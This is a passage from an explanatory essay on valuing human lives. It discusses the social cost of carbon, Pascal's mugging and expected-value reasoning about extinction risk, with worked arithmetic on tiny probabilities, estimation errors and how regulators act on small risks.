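Climate policy is the nearest thing to a test at a very large scale. According to *How to value a person's life*, the value of life is a major component of the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. So governments and economists can build such a value into decisions about global harm. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether officials would keep to the result if it required enormous spending on an unprecedented danger.

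### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

Multiplication can also mislead. Suppose that humanity could have 10^16 future lives, the estimate by Nick Bostrom quoted earlier, and that a project has a one in a trillion chance of securing them. Its expected value is

10^16 / 10^12 = 10,000 lives.

By this reasoning, the project beats one that is certain to save 9,000 people. But such a small chance is impossible to measure, and anyone can win the argument by imagining a larger future. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest seems to make handing over the wallet worthwhile.

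Errors in the estimates make this worse. Suppose 1,000 projects are each estimated to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, but only one works and the rest do nothing. If the estimates were right, each project would save 8,000 of the people now alive in expectation, but the true average is only eight. A donor who looks for the highest estimate will tend to choose the most exaggerated one. Some projects might also increase the danger. If a project is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected value is zero, however many future lives are counted.

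One reply is that most people don't estimate the risk to be tiny. If the risk is 5 percent, the median American estimate, and a government could lower it by one percentage point, the expected benefit would be 80 million lives, not counting anyone not yet born. There is serious doubt about whether a government could do this, but the chances involved aren't one in a trillion. The objection is stronger against an individual donation than against a large public programme.

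Ignoring small probabilities altogether also creates a problem, because small reductions in risk can add up across many people. Suppose a million people could each lower the risk by one in a billion. If they all dismiss the effect as too small to matter, together they give up a reduction of one in a thousand, which would save eight million lives in expectation.

Safety regulators routinely act on small probabilities. A rule that lowers each person's annual risk of death from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly save about 400 lives a year in a population of one million. But a project that lowers the risk of extinction by the same amount will most likely save nobody. Someone who accepts the first calculation can still hesitate over the second, because the risk of extinction isn't spread over many separate cases that would average out.

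That hesitation is a good reason to check the probability more carefully, since most of the error is likely to be there. Donors can ask what evidence supports an estimate, how often similar projects have worked, and whether the project still looks worthwhile if its effect is a thousand times smaller than claimed. The case for a project is much weaker if it depends on counting 10^16 future lives than if the project would be worth funding for the people already alive.
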